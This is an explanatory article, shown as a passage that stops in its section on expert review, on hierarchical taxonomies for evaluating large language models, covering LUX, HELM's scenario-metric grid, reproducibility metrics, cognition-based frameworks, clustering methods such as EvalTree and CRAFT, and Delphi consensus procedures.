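# Hierarchical taxonomies for evaluating large language models

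## What is a hierarchical evaluation taxonomy, and what does each level do?

A hierarchical evaluation taxonomy sorts what people test in a large language model (LLM) into named categories arranged in levels. The top level consists of a few broad domains. Each domain is divided into dimensions, and each dimension into components. Below the components are metrics, the rules for calculating scores. Researchers build these taxonomies because test results are numerous and unorganized. A developer may publish dozens of scores for one model, and a hospital choosing between two models then has to work out which scores are relevant to its work and which of its questions no score addresses.

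### From a test question to a claim about ability

The smallest unit of testing is the item, a single question or task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) gives an example from an anatomy quiz, in which the model chooses from four options the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The correct answer is homeostasis. A metric turns the model's answers into a number. The simplest metric, exact match, gives a point for each answer that is identical to the reference answer and averages the points over all items. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule.

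Testers can score one set of items on several metrics. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model scores 0.571 on the anatomy items by exact match, 0.551 when testers add disturbances such as typos, and 0.524 when they alter the dialect. Terminology also varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, uses "evaluation" for a set of test items. Others, according to its footnote, call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the whole testing exercise.

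Testers usually use test items to measure a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that they infer from test results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the benchmark GSM8K as an example. GSM8K's items are grade-school word problems, its metric is exact match, and the construct, which they call a "phenomenon", is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

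A list of benchmark scores does not adequately show what a model is good for, partly because the benchmarks' labels are imprecise. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. About 78% defined the construct they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness, which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two tests of "reasoning" may therefore have little in common with each other or with the work a buyer wants done. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required a specific output format, so a model could lose points for formatting errors unrelated to the construct.

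Even a sound score measures only a narrow part of what a model can do. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. If a model gets 80 of 100 anatomy questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 80%. If those 100 questions are a random sample, its generalized accuracy on anatomy questions is also estimated at 80%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Neither kind of accuracy measures how well the model summarises a patient's notes.

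A list of tests does not show which tests are missing. Liang and colleagues chose 16 core uses of language models to test and found that earlier work had evaluated each model on only 17.9% of them, on average. The original papers on two major models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common, which someone reading only one of the papers could not have noticed.

### LUX, from domains to components

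Levinson and Feldman (2026) also argue in *From Performance to Purpose* that most benchmarking concerns correctness, but a correct model may still be unusable because it is too slow, too expensive or doesn't protect private data well enough. To address this, the two University of Michigan researchers released the Language Model Utility Taxonomy (LUX) in February 2026. "Utility" means fitness for a real use.

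LUX divides evaluation into four domains. Performance is the model's ability to accomplish tasks. Interaction covers how users, the model and the surrounding systems deal with one another. Operations covers limits of cost, time and scale. Governance covers how the model handles data, keeps to its constraints and fits within institutional and legal rules. The four domains are divided into nine dimensions, and an appendix surveys metrics for each domain.

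| Domain | Dimension | Components | Measures from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Task validity | Accuracy, completeness, timeliness | F1 and BLEU (match with a reference answer); faithfulness to source text |
| Performance | Stability | Reproducibility, robustness, model confidence | Variation over repeated queries; perplexity as a sign of certainty |
| Interaction | Workflow | System integration, interface | Agents' use of outside tools; usability |
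| Interaction | Presentation | Clarity, accessibility, fit to the requested format | Readability, such as Kincaid reading level |
| Interaction | Traceability | Attribution to sources, visible reasoning | Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) |
| Operations | Cost | Usage fees, infrastructure, environmental and social costs | CEBench (spending against effectiveness) |
| Operations | Efficiency | Speed, concurrency | Time to first token; Smooth Goodput (many requests at once) |
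| Governance | Policy enforcement | Compliance with rules, risk from jailbreaks | JailBreakV (resistance to jailbreaks); HarmMetric (harmful content) |
| Governance | Security | Privacy, statefulness | PII-Scope (leaks of personal data); PersistBench (long-term memory) |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, and statefulness is how a model keeps and uses earlier context. Levinson and Feldman explicitly name the components of most dimensions. For presentation, cost and policy enforcement, they describe considerations in prose instead, so the boundaries between components are less clear.

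A domain is a broad area that could give someone reason to reject a model. For example, a bank could turn down the best performer over governance. A dimension groups related concerns within a domain. A component is the first level specific enough to measure, and a metric measures it. The metric level is less uniform than the levels above it. Time to first token is a metric in the strict sense, a rule that anyone can apply to any set of requests, while JailBreakV is a whole benchmark with its own test items, so two organisations that both "measure policy enforcement" could easily run tests with no items in common.

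### One path to the bottom

The path from performance through stability to reproducibility shows what is needed to turn a term into a measurement. Levinson and Feldman define stability as consistent, reliable output across variations in inputs and interactions, and reproducibility, more narrowly, as consistent output from identical prompts. According to the appendix, stability metrics mostly rely on repeated queries, but it gives no formula.

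*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula that fits, the total agreement rate, which is the share of items on which N identical runs all agree. TARa@N compares the final answers, and TARr@N compares the raw text. Here is an invented example with five multiple-choice questions and three runs.

| Question | Correct answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | All runs agree |
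|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | Yes |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| 3 | D | C | C | C | Yes |
| 4 | C | C | A | C | No |
| 5 | B | B | B | D | No |

The runs agree on three of the five questions, so TARa@3 is 60%. Accuracy is 80% in the first run and 60% in the others. Question 3 counts fully towards reproducibility even though the model gets it wrong every time. This is why *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) separates its reproducibility rate from its success rate. LUX also separates the two by putting accuracy under task validity.

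A reproducibility score is nearly meaningless without its matching rule and number of runs (N), because both affect the result. Comparing the runs two at a time, instead of requiring all three to match, gives questions 4 and 5 a third of a point each and raises the score from 60% to 73%. If the model wrote "B" twice on question 1 and "The answer is B" once, while repeating itself word for word on questions 2 and 3, TARr@3 would be 40%. The number of runs also changes the score for the same model. If a model answers a question B nine times in ten and C otherwise, independently each time, two runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, three runs with probability 0.73, and ten runs with probability of about 0.35.

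The component is worth having because models' results vary between runs. In 2024 Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have removed randomness, and saw accuracy vary by up to 15% between runs. Current models still vary. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents judged whether financial returns were predictable, answering yes or no three times for each of 20 data samples that contained no real pattern. All three answers matched in 80% of the samples for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B. Three coin tosses would match 25% of the time, so Qwen3-32B was only 20 percentage points above chance. With only 20 samples, the 95% confidence interval for Opus's 80% is roughly 58% to 92%, which is too wide to rank the top three models.

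This component of LUX also covers changes in a model that updates itself from feedback, which Levinson and Feldman note can be picked up by tests at several points in time. Such changes and run-to-run noise both cause disagreement between results, and a single figure mixes the two. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports an attempt to separate them. When 100 byte-identical requests for a ranking were resent at least a day later, 78 returned the same full ranking, against a preset pass mark of 99%. But in a further experiment, the median agreement between batches was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so nearly all the disagreement was already present on the first day. A five-day repeat gave the same small gap, though one day stood out from the rest.

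So LUX includes this number, but the user has to supply the formula, the items and the number of runs. LUX also sets no passing mark and no weight for reproducibility against, say, cost. Levinson and Feldman acknowledge this, calling LUX "a flexible framework, not a metric". More seriously, they report no procedure for choosing the categories and no expert review of them, in either the main text or the appendices. By contrast, clinicians reviewed the categories of MedHELM, a taxonomy of medical tasks.

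The lack of a selection procedure in LUX matters because other taxonomies divide evaluation differently. *Beyond Benchmark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests into general intelligence, professional expertise and alignment with human values, matches each to a stage of a model's training, and adds a fourth heading for economic, social, ethical and environmental value. It puts cost and ethics under one heading, whereas LUX separates operations from governance. Without a selection procedure, there is little basis for arguing that one division is better than the other. LUX is useful as a checklist because it includes questions about privacy and running costs that a leaderboard leaves out, but it is not evidence that its nine dimensions are the right ones.

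### What a line in the tree can stand for

The lines in a diagram like LUX's all look alike, but they can stand for different relations, and the scores mean different things accordingly.

A line between a parent category and a child in a taxonomy can mean "is a kind of". *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) gives a taxonomy for sorting benchmarks in which multilinguality includes code-switching (moving between languages in one conversation), multilingual interaction and dialectal flexibility. A code-switching test is therefore a kind of multilinguality test. Whatever defines the parent category holds for every child, but a model's performance can differ between children. For example, it may switch languages smoothly and still handle dialects poorly. A score for the parent is then an average over the kinds of test included, and it depends on the mix the tester chooses.

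A line between two levels can also mean "is a part of". NIST (2025) used a measurement tree this way in a pilot evaluation called ARIA, which scored three applications for risk on a scale up to 10. The tree's "validity/reliability" score has three parts: model testing with fixed prompts, red teaming (people try to make the application break its rules) and field testing (people use it in realistic settings). These are sources of evidence, not kinds of reliability, so leaving one out makes the parent incomplete, whereas leaving out a kind would make it narrower. Each score summarises what lies below it. For a travel-planning application, the red-teaming score of 2.88 was the average of 3.52 from the annotators and 2.24 from the testers' own impressions.

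The remaining relation is "supports", where the lower ability helps the higher one to succeed without being a type or part of it. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks defined their construct as a composite of sub-abilities. One of their examples is agentic capability, roughly the ability to carry out tasks by taking actions, which requires a model to recognise what the user intends and to produce structured output. Recognising intentions is not a kind of agency, but a model that is very bad at it will probably fail as an agent. A model that excels at it may still fail for other reasons.

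Supporting abilities also tend to support more than one thing, which fits poorly in a tree because each category has only one parent. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes constructs as a network with links to measures and to the outcomes they should predict, and allows one benchmark to probe several constructs. In LUX, Levinson and Feldman treat training data and model architecture as the foundation of all four domains and leave both outside the tree.

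How component scores combine depends on how the components relate to the ability above them. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on one component and 0.1 on another. If the components are two kinds of task in equal shares, the model succeeds on half of the tasks overall. If they are two necessary steps of one job, and failures are independent, it finishes the job 9% of the time. If they only support the ability above them, these scores alone don't determine the score for that ability.

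LUX mixes these relations without marking them. Reproducibility and robustness seem to be kinds of stability, the first under identical prompts and the second under reworded ones. Accuracy, completeness and timeliness look more like parts, because an accurate answer that is two years out of date may be useless. Model confidence covers both resistance to a user's persuasion and the communication of uncertainty. Resistance to persuasion is plausibly a kind of stability, but the communication of uncertainty fits poorly under that heading, because a model can be stable and still badly overconfident.

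The multilayer taxonomy in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides language into semantic competence, which concerns the meaning of words, sentences and longer discourse, and pragmatic competence, which concerns implied, nonliteral and socially situated use. These could be two kinds of language ability, two parts of one ability, or one ability that supports another. A reader has to know what a sarcastic remark literally means before working out what the speaker intends by it, which suggests that semantic competence supports pragmatic competence. If so, the two categories should not be at the same level, and a low pragmatic score might result from a semantic failure.

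### The grid as an alternative

Some concerns, such as bias, don't fit on a single branch. Levinson and Feldman write that bias permeates all their domains, and LUX has no category for it. HELM, the older Stanford framework behind the anatomy example, handles such concerns better because Liang and colleagues built it as a grid that crosses scenarios with metrics.

A scenario is something people want a model to do. It combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. (HELM calls the type of text the "domain", but this is not the domain at the top level of a tree.) HELM pairs 16 core scenarios with seven categories of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The pairings form a grid of 112 cells.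 Liang and colleagues filled 98 of them (87.5%) and left the other 14 visible as gaps.

Bias has its own column in this grid, so testers measure it in every scenario where they can. The grid also keeps a model's scores on different metrics together for each scenario, a link that a tree can lose. Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across HELM's scenarios, but on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, one of the most accurate models fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when testers altered the wording. A tester who measured only accuracy would miss that drop, and a tree that averages accuracy on one branch and robustness on another would hide it.

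The main drawback of grids is that they grow by multiplication. Each extra scenario needs up to seven more measurements, and crossing every task with every type of text and every language would produce far more scenarios than anyone could test. Liang and colleagues instead covered tasks, text types and languages separately, and acknowledged that this could hide interactions, such as poor detection of toxic language in text by marginalised groups. A grid also has no middle levels to help a reader group 98 numbers. HELM's 2022 results are now historical. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards take no new evaluations.

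The two layouts are compatible. LUX is close to a well-organised set of columns, because it lists respects in which a model can be good or bad and leaves the user to choose the tasks. It has no rows, so a reproducibility score of 60% on anatomy questions and one of 95% on summaries of clinical notes would go in the same place on the LUX tree. Separating them requires a second axis for scenarios.

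## Where do the categories come from?

Many taxonomies, like LUX, have no reported procedure for choosing their categories. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. In 24 of them, the researchers seem to have chosen categories by intuition, and 30 did not identify their method.

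Builders of evaluation taxonomies who want a firmer basis for their categories can take them from research on human cognition, have an algorithm group existing test items, or borrow a scheme made for another purpose. Each approach has a typical failure, and comparing the approach with a general procedure for building taxonomies makes that failure easier to see.

### A general procedure

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of attributes, which they call "dimensions", each with at least two possible values. Every object has exactly one value for each attribute, so the values must be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. The result looks more like HELM's combinations of task, text type and language than like LUX's tree, where "dimensions" are the middle level.

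The procedure has seven steps. The builder first decides who will use the taxonomy and for what, and derives from that a "meta-characteristic", a theme that every category has to follow from. A builder sorting computers would look at processors and memory if the buyers care about processing power, but more at the interface if they care about everyday use. The theme keeps the builder from recording every possible property and hoping for a pattern. The second step is to write down the conditions for stopping.

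The other five steps form a loop. The builder chooses between an empirical and a conceptual pass (step 3), carries it out (steps 4 to 6), checks the stopping conditions (step 7) and returns to step 3 if any condition is not met. In an empirical pass, the builder takes a sample of objects, looks for properties on which they differ and groups them into attributes. In a conceptual pass, the builder proposes attributes from existing knowledge, looks for real objects with each value of those attributes and revises the taxonomy accordingly.

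Nickerson and colleagues apply this method to mobile applications, which they sort by how people interact with them. In an empirical pass over voice calls, messaging and mobile TV, they find two attributes: whether the interaction happens in real time, and whether information flows both ways or only to the user. Mobile TV, for example, is real-time and one-way. Because this pass added attributes, they have to do another, which adds five more applications, such as navigation and advertising.

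The builder can choose from eight objective stopping conditions. They require, among other things, that the builder has examined all the objects or a representative sample, that every value applies to at least one object, that the last pass added, merged or split nothing, and that there are no duplicates. Five more are matters of judgement: the taxonomy should be concise, detailed enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, easy to extend and explanatory. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022), in *An update for taxonomy designers*, recommend at least one conceptual pass and one empirical pass. They would prioritise conceptual passes if the taxonomy sets out what should exist, and empirical passes if it describes what already exists.

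A taxonomy that meets these conditions is tidy and has a place for every object in the sample, but its labels may still be inaccurate. It could put two unrelated abilities under "reasoning", for example, because no step involves measuring an ability. Nickerson and colleagues aim for a useful taxonomy rather than a correct one, and the only sufficient sign of usefulness they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

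### Categories from human cognitive science

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It aims to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), using the range of human cognitive capabilities as the reference point. The framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has ten "faculties" at the top level, where LUX has domains. Below them are abilities and sub-abilities. Eight faculties are basic, and two are composites that draw on several others.

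| Faculty | What it covers | Some of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Visual, auditory and text perception |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Text, audio, actions, internal thoughts |
| Attention | Focusing on particular information | Selective attention, stimulus-driven attention |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Concept formation, observational learning |
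| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Semantic, episodic and prospective memory; forgetting |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deductive, inductive, abductive and analogical reasoning |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Metacognitive knowledge, monitoring and control |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, inhibitory control, working memory |
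| Problem solving (composite) | Solving problems in particular fields | Fluid reasoning, algorithmic problem solving, knowledge discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Social perception, theory of mind, social skills |

The framework describes what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues take this approach to stay neutral about a system's inner workings and avoid favouring any one way of building it. For example, research on human memory often concerns mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory, but an AI system may have nothing equivalent, so the framework covers only how well a system keeps track of information over time. The framework also has a separate entry for text perception, an ability that people lack, because people read text with their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives it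 directly as tokens (short chunks of text).

The framework doesn't always follow this rule. Its description of reasoning generally excludes "automatic pattern matching", which concerns how a system reaches an answer, so two systems could give identical correct answers and only one would count as reasoning. Likewise, the split between low-level vision (edges, colours) and high-level vision (objects, scenes) rests on evidence that the two are separable in humans, which isn't evidence that the same is true of a model.

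By comparing benchmarks against a list of human abilities, Burnell and colleagues could identify large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which nobody would find just by sorting existing tests. But they don't show how the research leads to their list. They give no general rule for including a faculty, and they discuss few rejected candidates. One is creativity, which they leave out as a separate faculty partly because the quality of novel work is hard to judge objectively. They "hypothesize" that the ten faculties capture what general ability requires.

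The origin of Fudan University's July 2026 taxonomy is better documented. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* describes how the team built it in four phases. The team first collected the constructs that recur in textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for influential theories and tests from the previous 50 years. The team used these to define each construct and list its possible parts.

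In the third phase, the team kept, merged or dropped constructs according to how distinct they were, how much they mattered for language models and what function they served, then sorted the remaining constructs into layers. Finally, it rewrote the definitions in terms of observable behaviour and produced a codebook for labelling research papers. The codebook has rules against false matches. For example, a paper does not count as a study of attention just because it covers a model's "attention" mechanism. The phases overlapped, and later work led the team to revise earlier decisions.

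The result has three layers at the top, 14 capability domains below them (at the level of LUX's dimensions), and 91 "subskills" as its components.

| Layer | Capability domains, with number of subskills | Total subskills |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception (5), attention (3), memory (4) | 12 |
| Constructed | Semantic competence (5), pragmatic competence (7), reasoning (5), emotion (5), theory of mind (6) | 28 |
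| Integrative | Metacognition (8), social reasoning and interaction (14), planning and decision-making (14), creativity and innovation (7), cultural competence (5), moral reasoning (3) | 51 |

One of the two criteria for assigning an ability to a layer is developmental precedence, or when the ability appears in human life. Researchers can measure attention and memory in infants, whereas performance on hard planning problems keeps improving into early adulthood. This supports putting attention and memory in the Primitive layer and planning in the Integrative layer.

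One ability functionally supports another if performing the second typically draws on representations or operations that belong to the first. For example, theory of mind (inferring what others think and want) supports moral reasoning, because judging an action by what someone intended requires working out the intention. It is not enough for two abilities to occur in the same task. Where the criteria conflict, functional support has more weight.

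Both criteria come from studies of people. The Fudan team calls the layers hypotheses and states that its construction process "does not independently validate its proposed dependency relations". One test it proposes is to improve a lower-layer ability in a model and see whether a higher-layer ability that depends on it reliably improves too.

The pattern the team starts from, which it calls ability inversion, gives some reason to doubt the developmental criterion. Models do well on difficult reasoning problems but still make mistakes in counting or simple symbol manipulation. If models gained abilities in the human order, this pattern should be rare. It could mean that models are weak in the basic abilities, which the layers would help to diagnose, or that their advanced abilities depend on different basic ones than humans' do.

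Some components also still read as descriptions of people. The team excludes biological sensing from perception, but its list of subskills includes "sensory signal transduction", the conversion of physical inputs into neural activity. One subskill of cultural competence is adapting intervention plans to a client's values without losing clinical integrity, and one subskill of metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking while working with an AI partner. Annotators rely only on observable outputs, so these definitions need not cause errors, but a tester would have to guess the equivalent skill in a model.

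### Do human categories fit models?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores are meaningful because the items relate to the trait in a known way in that population.

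Scores can be compared across groups only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that members of different groups, such as a person and a model, are equally likely to give any particular set of answers if they have the same level of the trait. Formally, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the set of answers, F is its distribution, ξ is the level of the trait and g is the group.

Without this condition, similar scores can have different causes. Personality questionnaires reverse some items, so that agreement lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every item gets 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones, so its average is 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample range from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait, so this model would look like a typical person.

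Besides that argument about tests, Sühr and colleagues make one about the categories themselves. Human constructs summarise regularities in the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. If models' behaviour has different regularities, the traits worth distinguishing are probably different too. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues similarly that AI systems share neither our evolutionary history nor our development, so we cannot safely assume that they resemble us. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues against transferring whole systems such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a hierarchy of human abilities, because the transfer would distort them.

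Neither team claims that models think like people. Burnell and colleagues present their framework as a starting point. They concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems and that these systems are likely to have processes humans lack. Fudan's team used research on humans to choose and arrange its categories, not to describe how models work internally, and dropped constructs with no meaningful counterpart in model behaviour, such as fine motor control.

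These replies address the charge of assuming a human mind inside the machine, but they don't fully answer the point about categories. Grouping deduction and analogy under reasoning implies that the two have something in common. Psychologists can check this in humans by seeing whether people who do well at one tend to do well at the other. Researchers have to check it again for models, even if every definition is purely behavioural.

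A list of human abilities is a sensible checklist for testing whether a system can do everything people can do, however models are organised. That is much of DeepMind's purpose. But Burnell and colleagues also want cognitive tests to help explain why a system fails, which requires the faculties to match real divisions in the system's behaviour.

### Categories grouped by machine

Deriving categories from the test items reduces the need for a theory of human minds. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a four-stage algorithm that turns a benchmark into a tree of capabilities.

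1. A language model reads each item and writes a short description of the capability it requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
3. A clustering method called K-means divides the items into groups around central points. The algorithm tries every number of groups from two up to a preset maximum and keeps the division with the best "silhouette score". It then divides each group in the same way, until every leaf of the tree is a single item.
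4. A language model names the groups from the bottom up, summarising the descriptions of each group's children.

The silhouette score is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. If an item's average distance is *a* from the rest of its own group and *b* from the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6.

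A tester can then score a model at every node. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024) got 75.1% on problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships.

The algorithm lists a model's weaknesses by working down the tree from the root. At each node it runs a binomial test, which gives the probability of a result at least this poor if the model's true accuracy equaled a threshold set by the user. It reports a node only if the node and all its sufficiently large children are significantly below the threshold. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic operations, the algorithm continues down the tree and may report abstract algebra instead.

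A low score is stronger evidence of a weakness when the category has more items. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 40%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 40% or lower less than 1% of the time on 40 items, but 17% of the time on ten. The score is therefore good evidence of a weakness with 40 items and weak evidence with ten. Narrow categories near the bottom of the tree often have too few items to support a conclusion. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for running many tests on one tree, and leave the user to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

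The groups seem to reflect more than similar wording. When Zeng and colleagues placed new items in the tree, models generally scored below the threshold on those assigned to weak nodes. Training data aimed at the weaknesses also raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at a generic capability.

A typical failure of machine-made categories is a misleading label. Zeng and colleagues built a category tree for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In a group the algorithm labelled as inclusive and ethical communication, small models such as Zephyr-7B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the items in this group were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Someone who read only the label could wrongly conclude that GPT-4 was bad at ethical communication.

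A more serious limit is that every leaf of the tree is an existing benchmark item, so an ability that no item tests does not appear. The builder's settings also affect the number of categories. *RepBench* (2026) made its taxonomy by machine, with the clustering algorithm set to produce 200 clusters. It ended up with 182 after a language model merged similar clusters and an audit looked for ones that only reflected how tests are run.

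EvalTree can put each item in only one place, which is a problem when an item requires two abilities. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grouping grading criteria instead of whole items. For example, a good answer to a maths problem might have to set up the right equation, solve it and give the units, and a model can fail at any of these. Each criterion becomes a separate leaf, so one item can contribute to several branches.

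Gupta and colleagues built such a tree from 20,443 pairs of prompts and criteria in finance and law, then fine-tuned four small open models on data aimed at each model's weak nodes. On held-out finance benchmarks, all four averaged higher with their method, CRAFT, than when EvalTree guided the choice of data. In law, CRAFT gave the best results for three of the four models, and the result for the fourth was within the range of random variation.

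### Categories borrowed from existing schemes

CRAFT also takes the top two levels of its tree from categories that the dataset's creators had already assigned, and its algorithm groups criteria only within those categories. This preserves the creators' distinctions but prevents any group from crossing them. If a model fails to cite its sources in both legal and financial answers, the tree records two separate weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues select only nodes with more than 30 criteria, so either weakness may have too few to be selected.

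Other builders have borrowed whole schemes. Zeng and colleagues note that the image dataset ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and that iNat2017 used a biological taxonomy. For language models, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* cites an analysis in which Zhang and colleagues sorted datasets by Bloom's taxonomy. Educators use this taxonomy to rank learning goals from remembering facts to creating something new. Zhang and colleagues found that the datasets clustered at the lower levels, remembering and understanding, and that few tested metacognition or creative reasoning.

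A borrowed scheme saves work, comes with definitions that people already know, and can include categories that no existing test covers, which is how Zhang and colleagues could find the gaps. Regulations and occupational classifications, such as O\*NET, the US database of jobs and their tasks, also contain categories that some of their users already rely on to make decisions. For example, a company that has to show compliance with a law needs results under the law's headings, even if psychologists would object to those headings.

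When borrowed categories fail, it is usually because their boundaries suit the original purpose and not the new one. Bloom's levels describe what teachers ask of students, who generally have to remember and understand something before they can create with it. A language model can write a passable sonnet and still get the date of a battle wrong, so a task's high level is no sign that it is hard for the model. Legal categories can cause a similar problem because legislators often define them by a type of harm or a duty, and a single category may need several unrelated tests.

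### Which steps the builders report

All the taxonomy builders in the table state a purpose, but they differ in whether they combine ideas with evidence from real objects and whether they say when to stop building.

| Taxonomy | Purpose | Conceptual work | Work with real objects | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (Burnell and colleagues) | Measure progress towards AGI | Draws on research into human cognition | No systematic pass reported | None given |
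| Fudan (*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*) | Organise evidence about models' capabilities | Textbooks and literature searches | Labels research papers with the finished taxonomy | None given |
| EvalTree (Zeng and colleagues) | Find a model's weaknesses and guide training | Left to a language model | Groups every item in a benchmark | Each leaf is one item |
| CRAFT (Gupta and colleagues) | Find weaknesses and guide training | Keeps the dataset authors' top categories | Groups every grading criterion | A level reaches the target number of top groups |

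Papers that build taxonomies often don't fully report how they did it. Kundisch and colleagues examined 160 such papers, 77% of which used Nickerson and colleagues' method. Only 53% stated a clear meta-characteristic, 48% gave their stopping conditions and 40% gave the number of passes. Just 22% met all seven of the study's criteria for transparent reporting.

EvalTree and CRAFT have explicit stopping rules, but these concern the shape of the tree. An algorithm can finish dividing a benchmark into single items whether or not the groups make sense. The two cognitive taxonomies have no stopping rule, which makes it hard to argue about whether they are complete. For example, DeepMind's framework has ten faculties and states no condition that a critic could cite to argue for an eleventh.

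*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes closer to alternating passes. The taxonomy's builders inspected sampled test items by hand and drafted categories for what each item requires. Over several rounds, language models then labelled further samples, and the builders reviewed the labels, collected disagreements at category boundaries and revised the definitions. A typical revision separated a model's stored knowledge from evidence in the prompt.

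Fudan's team had a similar opportunity to revise its categories when it used language models to label research papers, but it excluded 196 subskill labels that did not match its finished list. Many of these labels may have been errors by the models. Still, in Nickerson and colleagues' procedure, an object that doesn't fit is a reason to re-examine the categories.

One of Nickerson and colleagues' stopping conditions requires the builder of a taxonomy to find at least one object for every value or remove the value. Applied literally to an evaluation taxonomy whose objects are existing tests, this could do harm, because it would delete the categories that nobody has tested yet, which are among the most useful things a taxonomy can reveal. DeepMind's framework, for example, includes the generation of internal thoughts, which Burnell and colleagues concede may be impossible to evaluate. Removing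 that ability would make the taxonomy tidier, but keeping it implies that the ability matters, a claim that needs support from something other than existing tests.

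## How do experts build and check a taxonomy?

Experts can judge whether a category matters even when no test for it exists. Some taxonomy builders have a panel settle the categories through repeated rounds of rating, known as the Delphi method. Others draft the categories themselves and ask experts to review the draft, as in MedHELM. Either way, the result is evidence of expert opinion, and its value depends on which experts the builders chose and what questions they asked.

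### The Delphi method

The Delphi method produces a group judgement without a group discussion. Its key characteristics, according to Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, are anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. A typical study runs like this:

1. The organisers draft a list of items, usually from a literature review, and recruit a panel of experts.
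2. Each expert rates every item privately and can propose changes or additions.
3. The organisers send the panel a summary of the ratings and comments, without names.
4. The experts rate the items again and may change their minds in light of the summary.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until the ratings meet a stopping rule set in advance.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) followed this design in a study that ran from February to November 2024 and needed three rounds of scoring. Its organisers chose the method to keep dominant panellists from swaying the others. *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025) favours a ranking variant for its panel of ten, in which experts brainstorm, narrow down the list and then rank what is left.

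The stopping rule can require agreement, stability (the ratings have stopped changing, even if experts still disagree) or a fixed number of rounds. Agreement needs a numerical threshold. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds in Neurocore-SENSED, a study in which 77 spine surgeons decided what research on one kind of operation should report. An item had "strong agreement" if at least 75% of the surgeons endorsed it. Items with 50% to 75% endorsement went to another round, where they needed at least 66% to count as "moderate agreement". The panel agreed on 99 of the 183 proposed items.

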